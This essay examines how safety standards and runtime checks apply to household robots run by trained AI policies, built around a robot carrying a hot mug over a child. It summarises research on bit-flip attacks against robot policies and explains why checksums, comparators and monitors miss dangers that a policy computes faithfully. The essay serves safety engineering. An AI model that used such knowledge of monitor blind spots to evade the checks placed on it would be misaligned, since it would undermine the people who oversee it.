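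A child at a kitchen table may not be unusual in any of these ways, so the classifier's mistakes on familiar pictures are a closer comparison. According to the published figures, the classifier was right about 84% of the time, so it would have got about 1,280 of 8,000 familiar pictures wrong. The monitor flagged 1.03% of the 8,000, or about 82. Even if the classifier had got every flagged picture wrong, the monitor would have missed more than 90% of the mistakes.

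### The same path with intact and corrupted weights

Two hypothetical robots carry the mug along the same path over the child. Robot A's released weights produce this path. Robot B's released weights are better and would take the mug around the child, but a neutron has flipped one bit in the robot's memory. The flip changed a weight from 5 (00000101 in eight bits) to 69 (01000101), which happens to be enough to change the path.

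| Check | What it compares | Robot A, intact weights | Robot B, one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight checksum | The sum of the stored weights with the sum calculated at release | Pass | Alarm |
| Register test | A pattern read back with the pattern written | Pass | Pass |
| Clock monitor | Two oscillators | Pass | Pass |
| Matrix checksum | Two routes to the same total | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated inference | Two runs on the same saved input | Pass | Pass |

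The weight checksum detects the fault in robot B because the sum of the stored bytes is now 64 too high. The matrix checksum misses it because both routes use the stored 69, and repeated inference misses it because every run uses that value too. Robot B correctly executes f(x; θ′), where θ′ is the corrupted set of weights, so a check can detect the fault only if it uses some record of the original θ.

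Robot A passes every check because none of them uses any information about the child. The weight checksum in robot B does not use any either. It detects a change in memory, so it would raise the same alarm if the flipped bit had no effect on the path or if the kitchen were empty. In robot B, that change happens to cause the danger.

*An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) applies error-correcting memory to the weights of neural networks. This memory would likewise help robot B but not robot A. It would restore robot B's weight to 5, so the arm would go around the child, but it would preserve the weights that make robot A move the mug over the child.

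People at the table could not tell the two cases apart. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, similarly notes that accidental hardware faults and deliberate attacks can end in "the same unsafe physical consequence". The repair still depends on the cause, because reloading the released weights fixes robot B but not robot A.

### Fault-injection experiments

Robot B is possible, but a random bit flip will seldom have so large an effect. Researchers study the effects of bit flips through fault injection, in which they flip bits deliberately, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did on their emulated processor.

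Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, flipped bits in the stored 8-bit weights of several robot policies. On one set of simulated tasks, a policy succeeded in 80% of attempts with 300 random flips and 88% with none. Its success rate with flips averaged 90% over five random selections of bits, so the flips had no clear effect. In a test with a real arm, the policy put a block in a bowl in 16 of 20 attempts with 100 random changes to its weights and in 14 of 20 with none, a difference that chance easily explains.

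Flips chosen by an attacker are far more damaging. One to five reduced task success to zero in the more fragile policies, while other policies withstood dozens. On recorded inputs, 30 chosen flips pushed 60% of one policy's commands outside the undisturbed policy's normal range. The share of commands outside that range is a closer measure of danger than task success, although an unusual command can be harmless.

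Gao and colleagues describe 100% coverage as protecting all the weights with checksums or error-correcting codes. For a policy with seven billion 8-bit weights, they estimate that even parity, at one extra byte for every eight, would add about 0.9 gigabytes. They found that protecting only 3.1% of the weights kept one policy's success rate at 60% after 100 chosen bit flips, compared with 90% without any flips.

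In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied calculation errors by flipping bits in the results of multiplications. They assumed that error-correcting memory would protect the stored weights. Their main test system plays the video game Minecraft, using a language model (the planner) to divide a task into steps and a smaller network (the controller) to choose each action.

When the researchers introduced bit flips into the planner, success fell sharply at about two flips per 100 million bits, while the controller tolerated about one per 10,000. The controller chooses a new action at every step, so it can often recover from a bad one, whereas a bad plan can misdirect hundreds of actions.

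Xie and colleagues then added a range limit, which replaces any result outside the normal range with zero. This raised success from 0% to 85% on one task and from 0% to 83% on another, at a rate of one flip per 100,000 bits in the planner. A zero does less harm than a hugely inflated number, even though it does not restore the correct value. Doing every calculation twice was also highly reliable, but it at least doubled the overhead.

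Other experiments directly measured how many faults a check detects, using neural networks that do not control robots. *SANAI* (2026) embeds an error-correcting code in the weights. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) trains a small second network to recognise, from an image classifier's output scores, when an error in the weights has changed the classifier's answer. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) tests checks built into a processor for neural networks. The table compares their results with those of the matrix checksum and the monitor of normal behaviour.

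| Check | Injected faults | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code in the weights | 70,192 single flips in stored weights | All detected | *SANAI* |
| Checks built into the processor | Faults at a range of rates | More than 98% detected | *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* |
| Second network | Single errors in the weights | More than 90% accuracy | Cano-Páez and colleagues |
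| Monitor of normal behaviour | Weight flips that badly reduced the classifier's accuracy | 88.1% of inputs flagged on average | Sateesan and Dushku |
| Matrix checksum | 400 single flips in the bits that set a result's scale | 76% detected | Khosla |
| Matrix checksum | 600 cases with flips in a result's least significant bits | None detected | Khosla |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies injected different faults and counted detection differently. Khosla's zero looks worse than it is, because in a sample of these cases the flips changed the affected values by only about 0.4% to 3%. The result for the monitor of normal behaviour also looks worse than it is. Eight of the 18 corrupted versions of the classifier in that test were as accurate as the original, and the monitor flagged them no more often than the original. A checksum would probably flag these harmless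 changes too.

### What the detection rates leave out

All these experiments use the undisturbed network as the standard, so they do not count the network's own mistakes as missed faults. The real arm in Gao and colleagues' experiment failed in 6 of 20 attempts with no flipped bits. Perfect error correction would have restored the policy that produced those failures.

Some studies exclude mistakes the network makes without injected faults. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests a medical language model on 60 exam questions. The model answered 43 correctly on fault-free hardware, and the researchers injected faults only for those 43 and counted how many answers became wrong. Cano-Páez and colleagues likewise used only images that the unaltered classifier had recognised correctly.

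*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) uses the same standard when it defines fault coverage as the fraction of fault-induced accuracy loss that a protective measure prevents. Suppose a network is right 70% of the time on sound hardware, 50% with faults, and 68% with faults and protection. The measure prevents 18 of the 20 percentage points of loss, so its coverage is 90%. The network is still wrong 32% of the time, and faults account for only 2 of those 32 percentage points.

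These choices make sense for studying hardware, because measuring the effect of a flipped bit requires holding everything else constant. But a manufacturer who uses such a figure as evidence that a robot is safe is relying on an experiment that did not test for that.

The robot experiments also mainly measured whether the robot completed its task. An arm that carries the mug over the child to the right person has completed it. Suh and colleagues saw a real robot with camera faults make unintended contact with objects even in successful runs.

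In the medical experiment, flipping one of the top eight bits of a calculation's result changed the model's final answer in only 5.8% of trials but changed its full text in 84.9%. Checking only the final answer would have missed most of these changes. Similarly, a flipped bit could change an arm's path without affecting whether the drink arrives, and the success rates would not reflect the changed path.

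Manufacturers also can't use these experiments to predict how often such faults will occur in homes. Khosla says his rates do not estimate this. Xie and colleagues studied chips run at reduced voltage to save energy, and the lower voltage makes calculation errors more frequent.

### What diagnostic coverage means

An engineer might respond that the robot simply needs better diagnostics. Functional safety has a measure for this, diagnostic coverage, which IEC 61508 defines as the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect while the system is running:

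DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and λ_DU is the rate of those they miss. The Class C figure of 99.6% is the coverage for one kind of fault, errors in fixed memory.

Engineers calculate both rates from a list of ways the hardware can break. Correct execution of the released weights is not on that list, so it adds nothing to either rate. Coverage can therefore reach 100% without making the policy any less dangerous.

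Suppose a robot is switched on all year and its hardware fails dangerously 1,000 times per billion hours, or about 0.0088 times a year. The household asks for two hot drinks a day, and the policy makes the robot carry 1.5 of every 1,000 drinks over someone.

| Diagnostic coverage | Undetected dangerous hardware failures per year | Drinks carried over someone per year, on sound hardware |
|---|---|---|
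| 90% | 0.00088 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 0.00009 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.1 |

Most of these drinks will not spill, so the last two columns do not measure equal amounts of harm. Better coverage has no effect on the last column, but it is still worth having because a hardware failure could be just as serious when it happens.

According to VDE's report, Annex H of IEC 60730-1 allows manufacturers to satisfy the requirements of the fault table with measures other than the ones listed. They can replace a memory test with a better one, for example, but they must still address the same faults.

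A manufacturer could add "carries hot liquid over a person" to the list of faults. The mug's path would then count as a dangerous failure that the existing tests cannot detect, so the calculated coverage would fall. To raise it again, the manufacturer would need a test that uses the positions of the mug and the people.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The argument that runtime checks miss a faithfully computed danger applies only to checks that use the computation as their reference, including all five in the comparison of robots A and B. A monitor of normal behaviour is a partial exception, since it flags some correct computations on unusual inputs.

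One way to examine a proposed check is to ask whether its result could change if the child left the kitchen. A weight checksum would stay the same, so it cannot detect danger to the child. The result of a monitor of normal behaviour could change because the camera image would be different, but a new tablecloth might change it just as easily. A useful check needs both information about the scene and a rule about what is dangerous in it.

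A separate monitor could, for example, measure where the mug and the people are and stop the arm before the mug passes over anyone. If it measured accurately and acted in time, it would stop both robot A and robot B without any information about their weights.

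## Whether a second channel can detect it

If both of a robot's channels run the same policy, they make the same mistake. A second channel with a different policy might take the mug around the child when the first policy would not, and comparing the two outputs would then reveal the danger. Diverse channels are therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that redundancy cannot help against a systematic fault.

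### The structures the standards allow

Annex H of IEC 60730-1 and Annex R of IEC 60335-1 list the channel structures a manufacturer may use for each class. The table gives the structures in VDE's report, and its last column applies them to the mug example.

| Class | Structure | How it deals with a fault | Detects the path over the child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Single channel with functional test | Feeds test data to a part before using it | No |
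| B | Single channel with periodic self-test | Tests its parts repeatedly during operation | No |
| B | Dual channel without comparison | Has two independent means of carrying out the function | Only if the second has its own test for danger |
| C | Single channel with periodic self-test and monitoring | Adds independent monitoring, for example of timing and sequence | Not by monitoring timing and sequence |
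| C | Identical dual channels with comparison | Compares the outputs of two copies | No |
| C | Diverse dual channels with comparison | Compares the outputs of two different designs | Sometimes |

Annex H also permits other structures that are equally safe. Manufacturers can use Class C measures in Class B software, but they don't have to. Most household appliances need only Class B, so most don't need a comparison between channels.

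A Class C control that compares two channels still needs other ways to detect any faults the comparison misses. It also needs an independent way to carry out the safe response, such as a separate switch for the heater. Annex H counts the failure of one channel as an error, because the control can no longer compare the two.

### Two copies of the same policy

If a trained policy computes a path over a child, a second computer with the same weights, camera image and random noise computes the same path. The comparator, which checks the two outputs against each other, finds no difference and raises no alarm. Ariane 501's two inertial units both failed from the same software error because they were identical.

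The copies could disagree if each had its own noise or camera, but experiments suggest this helps only a little. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models, which answer questions about images, three times each on the same path-following puzzles. Runs of the same model mostly succeeded and failed on the same images. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42% to 74% of cases, although a great many sequences were possible.

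Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied networks that find objects in images from a driving simulator. One network got 19% of the items in an average image wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections. When a second copy of the network used images from a camera 30 centimetres to the side, both copies got the same 16% wrong. When a different network used images from the original camera, both networks got the same 10% wrong. Changing the network removed more of the shared errors than changing the view.

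### Two different designs

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and a comparator checks the programs' outputs against each other as they run. Suppose a washing machine's heater should turn off at 90 °C, but one team types 99 instead of 90. When the water reaches 90 °C, only the correct program turns the heater off, so the comparator detects a systematic fault while the machine is running, even though every component works.

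The formal argument about checks on the computation does not rule this out, because the reference here is another program.

Aircraft and railways used this method decades ago. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the Airbus A310, where two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

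Comparing two programs cannot reveal a mistake that both contain. If 99 is a mistake in the requirements, both teams will write 99. Teams may also make the same mistake independently. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested how often this happens.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had already tested thoroughly.

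The programs were individually reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes came from difficult geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot the zero-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another failed. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on these matters, so a better one might not have helped.

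Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that its student participants had worked too casually, that the task was too small and that more rigorous development would have eliminated most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had given different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics' later study counted faults but did not test whether failures were independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs in which one of the critics took part, did test this and also rejected independence. I find the reply convincing on this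 point, although student programs of a few hundred lines are weak evidence for the size of the effect in industry.

The reply also contains the best evidence in favour of diversity. When three of the 27 programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Diversity therefore helped a great deal, but the failure rate was still roughly forty times the rate of about 0.000001 expected if the programs failed independently.

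*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Models from several companies wrote programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

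Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and voting helped mainly by overruling it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, where at least two of their three programs were wrong.

### When two policies make the same mistake

For a comparator to miss a dangerous command from the first policy, the second policy must also err on that demand, and the two outputs must be similar enough to pass:

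P(missed) = P(first errs) × P(second errs, given that the first errs) × P(outputs match, given that both err)

Suppose each policy errs dangerously once in 1,000 demands. If their errors are independent, both err on one demand in a million. If the second has a 30% chance of erring when the first does, both err on 3 demands in 10,000, 300 times as often. In a household that asks for two hot drinks a day, both would then err about once every four and a half years instead of once every 1,400 years. The second policy still exposes at least 70% of the first one's dangerous commands, provided the comparator notices whenever only one policy errs.

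A manufacturer could not easily prove the lower figure. As with a limit of one failure per million hours, it would need about three million demands without a joint error. If 1,000 robots each served two drinks a day, reaching that number would take about four years. Butler and Finelli argue more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

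Trained policies can end up with the same errors in more ways than programs written by separate teams can. Two manufacturers may start from the same base model (a large network trained on general data) and train it further on the same public recordings of robots. If nobody sits in the mug's path in those recordings, neither policy learns to go around a person, even if the two networks have different designs.

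The 30% figure is an assumption, but measurements on language models suggest that it is reasonable. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. They express the chance that both accept a false claim in terms of the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

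If two channels have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second errs when the first does is p + ρ(1 − p). When errors are rare, this is almost exactly ρ. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, using one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal signals.

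Despite this reduction, both models accepted a false claim almost as often across families (8.9%) as within them (9.8%). With another method of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse. But the models in these tests erred often, so p₁p₂ accounted for much of the total. If each model erred only once in 1,000 times, nearly all joint errors would come from the correlation, and reducing it from 0.36 to 0.26 would eliminate more than a quarter of them. Choosing an unrelated base model may therefore help a robot manufacturer more than it helped in these tests, if the correlation is the same for rare errors.

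Many robot policies are built on vision-language models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 of these models and found correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. It estimated that all 17 together were worth fewer than three independent voters.

Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. This figure rests on only 17 problems.

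Several studies measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which corresponds to the last factor in the formula for a missed command. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time in one dataset, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% in another, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. Two better policies may therefore make fewer errors but be more likely to make the same error when both are wrong.

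Results for robots are less precise. In Peng and colleagues' household tests, every policy completed less than 2% of runs safely in two of the six groups of tasks, so some tasks were hard for all of them. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that all the policies it tested on a real arm tended to repeat movements and grip objects unsteadily, but differed in how well they recovered from mistakes. Neither result shows how often two policies would make the same dangerous mistake in the same situation, such as carrying a mug over a child.

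### How much disagreement to allow

A comparator works well when there is only one right answer. The water temperature determines whether the heater should be on, so any disagreement between the channels indicates a mistake. Numerical outputs need only a small tolerance for rounding differences, which made some programs appear to disagree in an experiment before Knight and Leveson's.

A robot arm can usually do a task in many acceptable ways. Suppose one policy moves a mug past a child 40 centimetres to the left, and a second policy moves it 40 centimetres to the right. Both paths are safe, but they are 80 centimetres apart. If the first policy instead moves the mug straight over the child, its path is only 40 centimetres from the second policy's.

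The dangerous path, over the child, is closer to a safe path than the two safe paths are to each other. A tolerance above 80 centimetres lets the robot go either way around the child but also allows the path over the child. A tolerance below 40 centimetres catches that path but stops the robot whenever the policies choose opposite sides. Averaging the two safe paths would be worse, because the average goes directly over the child.

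Needless stops could soon outnumber useful ones. If the policies choose opposite sides in 10% of requests, the household that requests two drinks a day would have 73 needless stops a year. With the earlier error rates, a comparator with a tight tolerance would catch a dangerous command from the first policy about once every two years. By then the household would have had nearly 150 false alarms and may well have switched the comparator off.

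Policies may not produce commands that a comparator can compare directly. *PACE-Bench* (Ly and Le, 2026) ran three robot policies from the same 380 starting situations. The policies differed in how they represented movements, how many commands they produced per decision and when they replanned. The best policy succeeded 370 times and the worst 270 times, so the best succeeded in at least 100 situations where the worst failed. A comparator would have to convert the commands to a common form and would still find many disagreements, most of them probably harmless.

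One remedy is to make the policies more alike, for example by training both on demonstrations that always go left, but this removes some of the diversity that makes the comparison useful. Knight and Leveson made the same criticism of their critics' later study, whose 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the programs would be comparable.

Nagao and Machida measured this trade-off. Two closely related networks were both wrong on 15% of the items in an average image, and only one was wrong on about 9%. For two very different networks, the figures were 7% and about 25%. The more diverse pair therefore had about half as many hidden errors but nearly three times as many disagreements to resolve.

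### Deciding what to do after a disagreement

Disagreement between two channels does not show which one is wrong. This hardly matters in a washing machine, because turning the heater off is safe whichever channel is wrong. A robot carrying a mug of boiling water has no such simple response, because if the comparator stops the arm when the mug is already above a child, the child is still in danger. The comparison therefore has to cover the planned path before the arm moves, but a policy that produces only one short movement at a time has no complete path to compare.

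A third policy would allow a majority vote, but the majority can be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

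A second channel can avoid the tolerance problem by checking the first channel's path instead of proposing its own. It then accepts both safe paths, however far apart they are, and rejects the path over the child. If the second channel is another network trained on similar data, it may miss the same dangers as the policy. A simple independent safety channel, with its own sensor and a written rule about where the mug may go, is less likely to make the same mistakes.

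## Applying the rules for avoiding systematic faults to a trained policy

If the command that takes the mug over the child is a systematic fault, the appliance standards address it through the development process. An assessor would expect the robot's manufacturer to provide the same evidence as a washing machine manufacturer: requirements, a design, reviewed code, test results and records of changes. A trained policy consists of inference code, which runs the network, and the network's weights. The manufacturer can provide all of this evidence for the inference code but only some of it for the weights.

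### Inference code and weights

The specification of inference code describes operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A reviewer can check each line of code against that description, and a tester can compare the results with those of a slower program known to be correct. Passing these checks is good evidence that the robot computes f(x; θ) correctly, but they would not have caught the problem in the mug example, where the robot already computed it correctly.

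*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, explains that data essentially determine how a learned component behaves, whereas instructions do so in classical software. The table applies the rules in VDE's report to both parts of the policy.

| Rule | Inference code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Describe each safety function and its response time | Yes | Partly, because nobody can list every correct output |
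| Make modules traceable to requirements | Yes | No |
| Write structured code that follows a coding standard | Yes | Not applicable |
| Check the code against the module specification by static analysis | Yes | Only for very small networks |
| Plan the tests and document the results | Yes | Yes, for the policy as a whole |
| Use tools that have proved suitable in many applications | Yes | Partly |
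| Identify every version | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse the effect of each change on safety | Yes | Only by testing the whole policy again |

An assessor can trace a requirement to a line of a washing machine's program, but can't trace "never carry hot liquid over a person" to particular weights in a trained policy. Even if researchers found a part of the network that seemed to detect people, retraining might remove it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a slightly different training set can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily.

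The manufacturer may still be able to trace a mistake to a stage of development. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained model. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right behaviour, the training data may be a poor sample of real situations, or the training program may settle on a poor solution. If nobody sat at the table in any of the demonstrations, the manufacturer can trace the mistake to the data and change them.

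The rule about tools is only partly met because the training program acts as a compiler without offering the same assurance. Unlike a correct compiler, which preserves the meaning of the source code, a correct training program reduces the average error on the training data and can still produce dangerous weights. Two annexes in IEC's 2025 draft of the software part of IEC 61508 are relevant here, one on systems configured by data and the other on confidence in development tools.

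Static analysis of a network means proving that it has some property for every input in a given range. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) write in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that existing tools are far from able to do this for large robot policies. They therefore gave the final choice of movement to a small network with two layers of 32 units. In one of their tests, this network received 11 distance readings from a laser scanner and a short list of numbers from a large model that had processed the camera image and the instruction.

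A verification tool then searched for ranges of inputs in which the small network never chose an unsafe movement, whatever numbers the large model sent. The guarantee is statistical, with a stated confidence that at most a small fraction of the certified inputs lead to unsafe movements. Outside those ranges, the robot still needed a check while running.

This is a partial counterexample to the view that nobody can analyse weights. The analysis worked because a laser scanner measures the distance to an obstacle directly. A proof that hot liquid never passes over a person would require the small network to receive equally simple measurements of where the mug and the people are.

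### How the car industry's techniques fared

Salay and colleagues carried out a similar exercise for cars in 2017. The software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 development techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units. The researchers sorted these 34 by whether developers could use them for machine learning as they stood, after adaptation or not at all.

About 40% of the rules for avoiding systematic faults did not apply to a trained policy. For example, the rule against using the same variable name for two purposes has no equivalent in a network. Testing at the boundaries of the input range applied unchanged, because the tester does not need to see inside the software. Walk-throughs, in which reviewers follow the program's logic by hand, had to be adapted because people cannot read a network that way.

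Salay and colleagues blamed the standard for part of this result. Its techniques assume languages such as C, so they are also a poor fit for some mature styles of conventional programming. They proposed that the standard describe the purpose of each technique instead of its details. A developer would then have to use some accepted method of making the software clearer, which need not be a rule about variable names.

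The 40% figure is based on the assumption that machine learning implements single components within a programmed system. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage "end-to-end" learning, where one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. The policy in the mug example is end-to-end, so the standard's techniques would probably fit it less well.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined why some techniques become unusable. They calculated the share of verification methods (such as inspection and static analysis) and testing methods that remain usable under two conditions, giving more weight to methods the standard recommends more strongly.

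| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot understand the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A large robot policy often starts with neither a specification nor an implementation that people can understand, which is worse than the case in either row. The manufacturer can still write a specification, and the second row suggests that this would make nearly all the testing methods usable. But the 97% figure applies only to a complete specification, so a manufacturer with only a few written rules can test only what those rules cover.

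Both studies used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which was replaced by a second edition in 2018. Their counts are therefore out of date, but the two obstacles they identified remain.

### Requirements for behaviour and data

Salay and Czarnecki proposed replacing the complete specification with two documents. One is a partial specification, which contains the strongest rules the developers can state. Like Burton's guarantee, such a rule can require the output to have a certain property if the input meets certain conditions.

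A partial specification can also describe how the output should respond to a change in the input. If F is the policy and g is a change that should not matter, such as a different tablecloth, the rule is:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I

A tester can check this without knowing the correct path, by changing the tablecloth in a recorded image and comparing the policy's commands for the original and changed images. This would catch some of the sensitivity to appearance that Peng and colleagues found on their real arm, but not a policy that carries the mug over the child regardless of the tablecloth.

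The other document requires the data used in training and testing to cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples where the risk is higher. For the mug, the manufacturer could require demonstrations with adults and children in every seat, reaching, leaning and standing up. A reviewer can check the recordings against this list, much as they would check code against a module specification.

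Salay and Czarnecki also wanted developers to examine why each test passed or failed. A policy might go around a child in every test because the child always sat on a red chair, and then fail in a home with white chairs. Finding the reason requires some insight into the network, which is hard to get. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) assessed four techniques for explaining trained models against four activities that functional safety requires, and judged none fully adequate for any activity.

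### How many trials the manufacturer needs

Because nobody can review the weights line by line, tests have to provide most of the evidence. Annex H already includes statistical testing as a way to verify a software module by running it, so this kind of evidence is not new to appliance assessors.

Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement with probability p on each request, independently of the other requests. The chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/1,000, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 requests:

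0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So if about 3,000 representative trials pass without a dangerous movement, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000. IEC (2000) gives the general formula in an annex to part 7 of an older edition of IEC 61508:

n > −ln α / p

Here α is 1 minus the confidence level. For 95% confidence, −ln α is about 3, and for 99% it is about 4.6, which raises the number of trials to 4,600. The annex gives initial guidelines for ready-made software such as operating systems and compilers. The same mathematics applies to a policy, but the conditions for using it are harder to meet.

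The formula applies only if no trial fails. With one failure, the manufacturer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Even a policy that fails on one in 10,000 requests has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 3,000 trials.

At two minutes per trial, 3,000 trials take 100 hours, which is practical. But a limit of 1 in 1,000 is weak for this hazard. In a household that asks for two hot drinks a day, a policy that failed at that rate would carry a hot drink over someone about once every 500 days.

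Morikawa and Matsubara suggest deriving the limit from a formula for safety sensors. The probability of a safe output has to exceed 1 − L/D, where L is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of requests per hour. At SIL 2, L is one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot gets two requests for drinks a day, D is 1/12, so the policy may err on at most 12 requests in a million. Supporting that error rate at 95% confidence takes about 250,000 trials without a failure, or nearly a year of testing day and night with one robot. Corsi and colleagues also consider the amount of testing needed infeasible for systems that must be right 99.999% of the time, which by the same confidence calculation would take 300,000 trials.

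### What a new home or new weights do to the result

IEC's annex, like Ladkin and Littlewood, requires the test inputs to have the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose someone sits in the mug's path in 2% of the 3,000 trials, and the policy is dangerous only in those cases. Then only 60 trials test the danger. If all 60 succeed, they support the claim that the probability of failure when someone is in the path is at most about 5%, because 3/60 = 0.05.

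In a home like the test kitchen, that still gives 0.02 × 0.05 = 1/1,000 for all requests. In a small kitchen where someone sits in the path half the time, it gives 0.5 × 0.05 = 1/40. At two drinks a day, the same evidence allows a dangerous movement every 20 days in the small kitchen, compared with every 500 days in a home like the test kitchen.

A better plan is to put someone, or a mannequin, in the path in all 3,000 trials. If none fails, the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for those cases, or 1 in 2,000 requests in the small kitchen and 1 in 50,000 in the other home. The manufacturer then has to know how often people sit in the path, and the trials have to represent the many ways they do.

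The trials must also be independent with respect to the cause of failure. Running 3,000 trials with the same mannequin in the same chair provides much less evidence than running them in 3,000 different scenes. The manufacturer also has to notice every failure, and a mug that passes over someone without spilling will go unnoticed unless a camera or an observer records it.

Retraining creates a different problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Part 7 of IEC 61508 describes impact analysis, which developers use to decide whether to reverify only the changed module, all affected modules or the complete system. Correcting a value from 99 to 90 in a washing machine's software may affect only one module. After retraining, however, developers cannot tell which behaviour has been affected, so Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers have to validate the whole system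 again.

After retraining, developers can use old tests to find out whether the new weights have made something worse. But if they retrain until the policy passes a fixed set of tests, they have fitted it to those tests and the formula no longer applies, so they need new scenes for the final trials. A manufacturer that updates its robots every month could perhaps run 3,000 new trials each time, but not 250,000.

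Morikawa and Matsubara also consider approval based on a long record of use, which under IEC 61508 requires a year or more of experience. They rate this as one of the two cheapest and easiest of their five approaches, but it does not permit retraining. A manufacturer that relied on it could not correct a dangerous movement without giving up the approval.

### Assurance cases and new standards

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a written argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence. The main claim for the robot might be that it does not carry hot liquid over people. Supporting claims, each with its own records, would cover the data, training, tests and any separate protection.

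The car industry now has a document for this, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It treats insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors as separate causes of unsafe behaviour, and its scope includes safety requirements, data quality and completeness, verification and the evidence for an assurance argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the process to a network that detects objects, but does not cover every requirement.

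Aviation is taking a similar approach. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the industry's interest in functions that developers infer from data instead of coding from requirements. The industry's standard for developing such functions, ED-324, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG 114* page gives 31 December 2026 as its target publication date.

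Research on assurance cases also covers models that resemble robot policies. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable arguments for cars controlled by vision-language-action models, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) deals with AI more generally.

An assurance case can reveal missing evidence, for example if nobody can point to a test with a child at the table, but it cannot replace that evidence. If an argument is based on 60 relevant trials, organising it well does not add any test evidence to those trials.

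### Whether "other methods" can satisfy the annex

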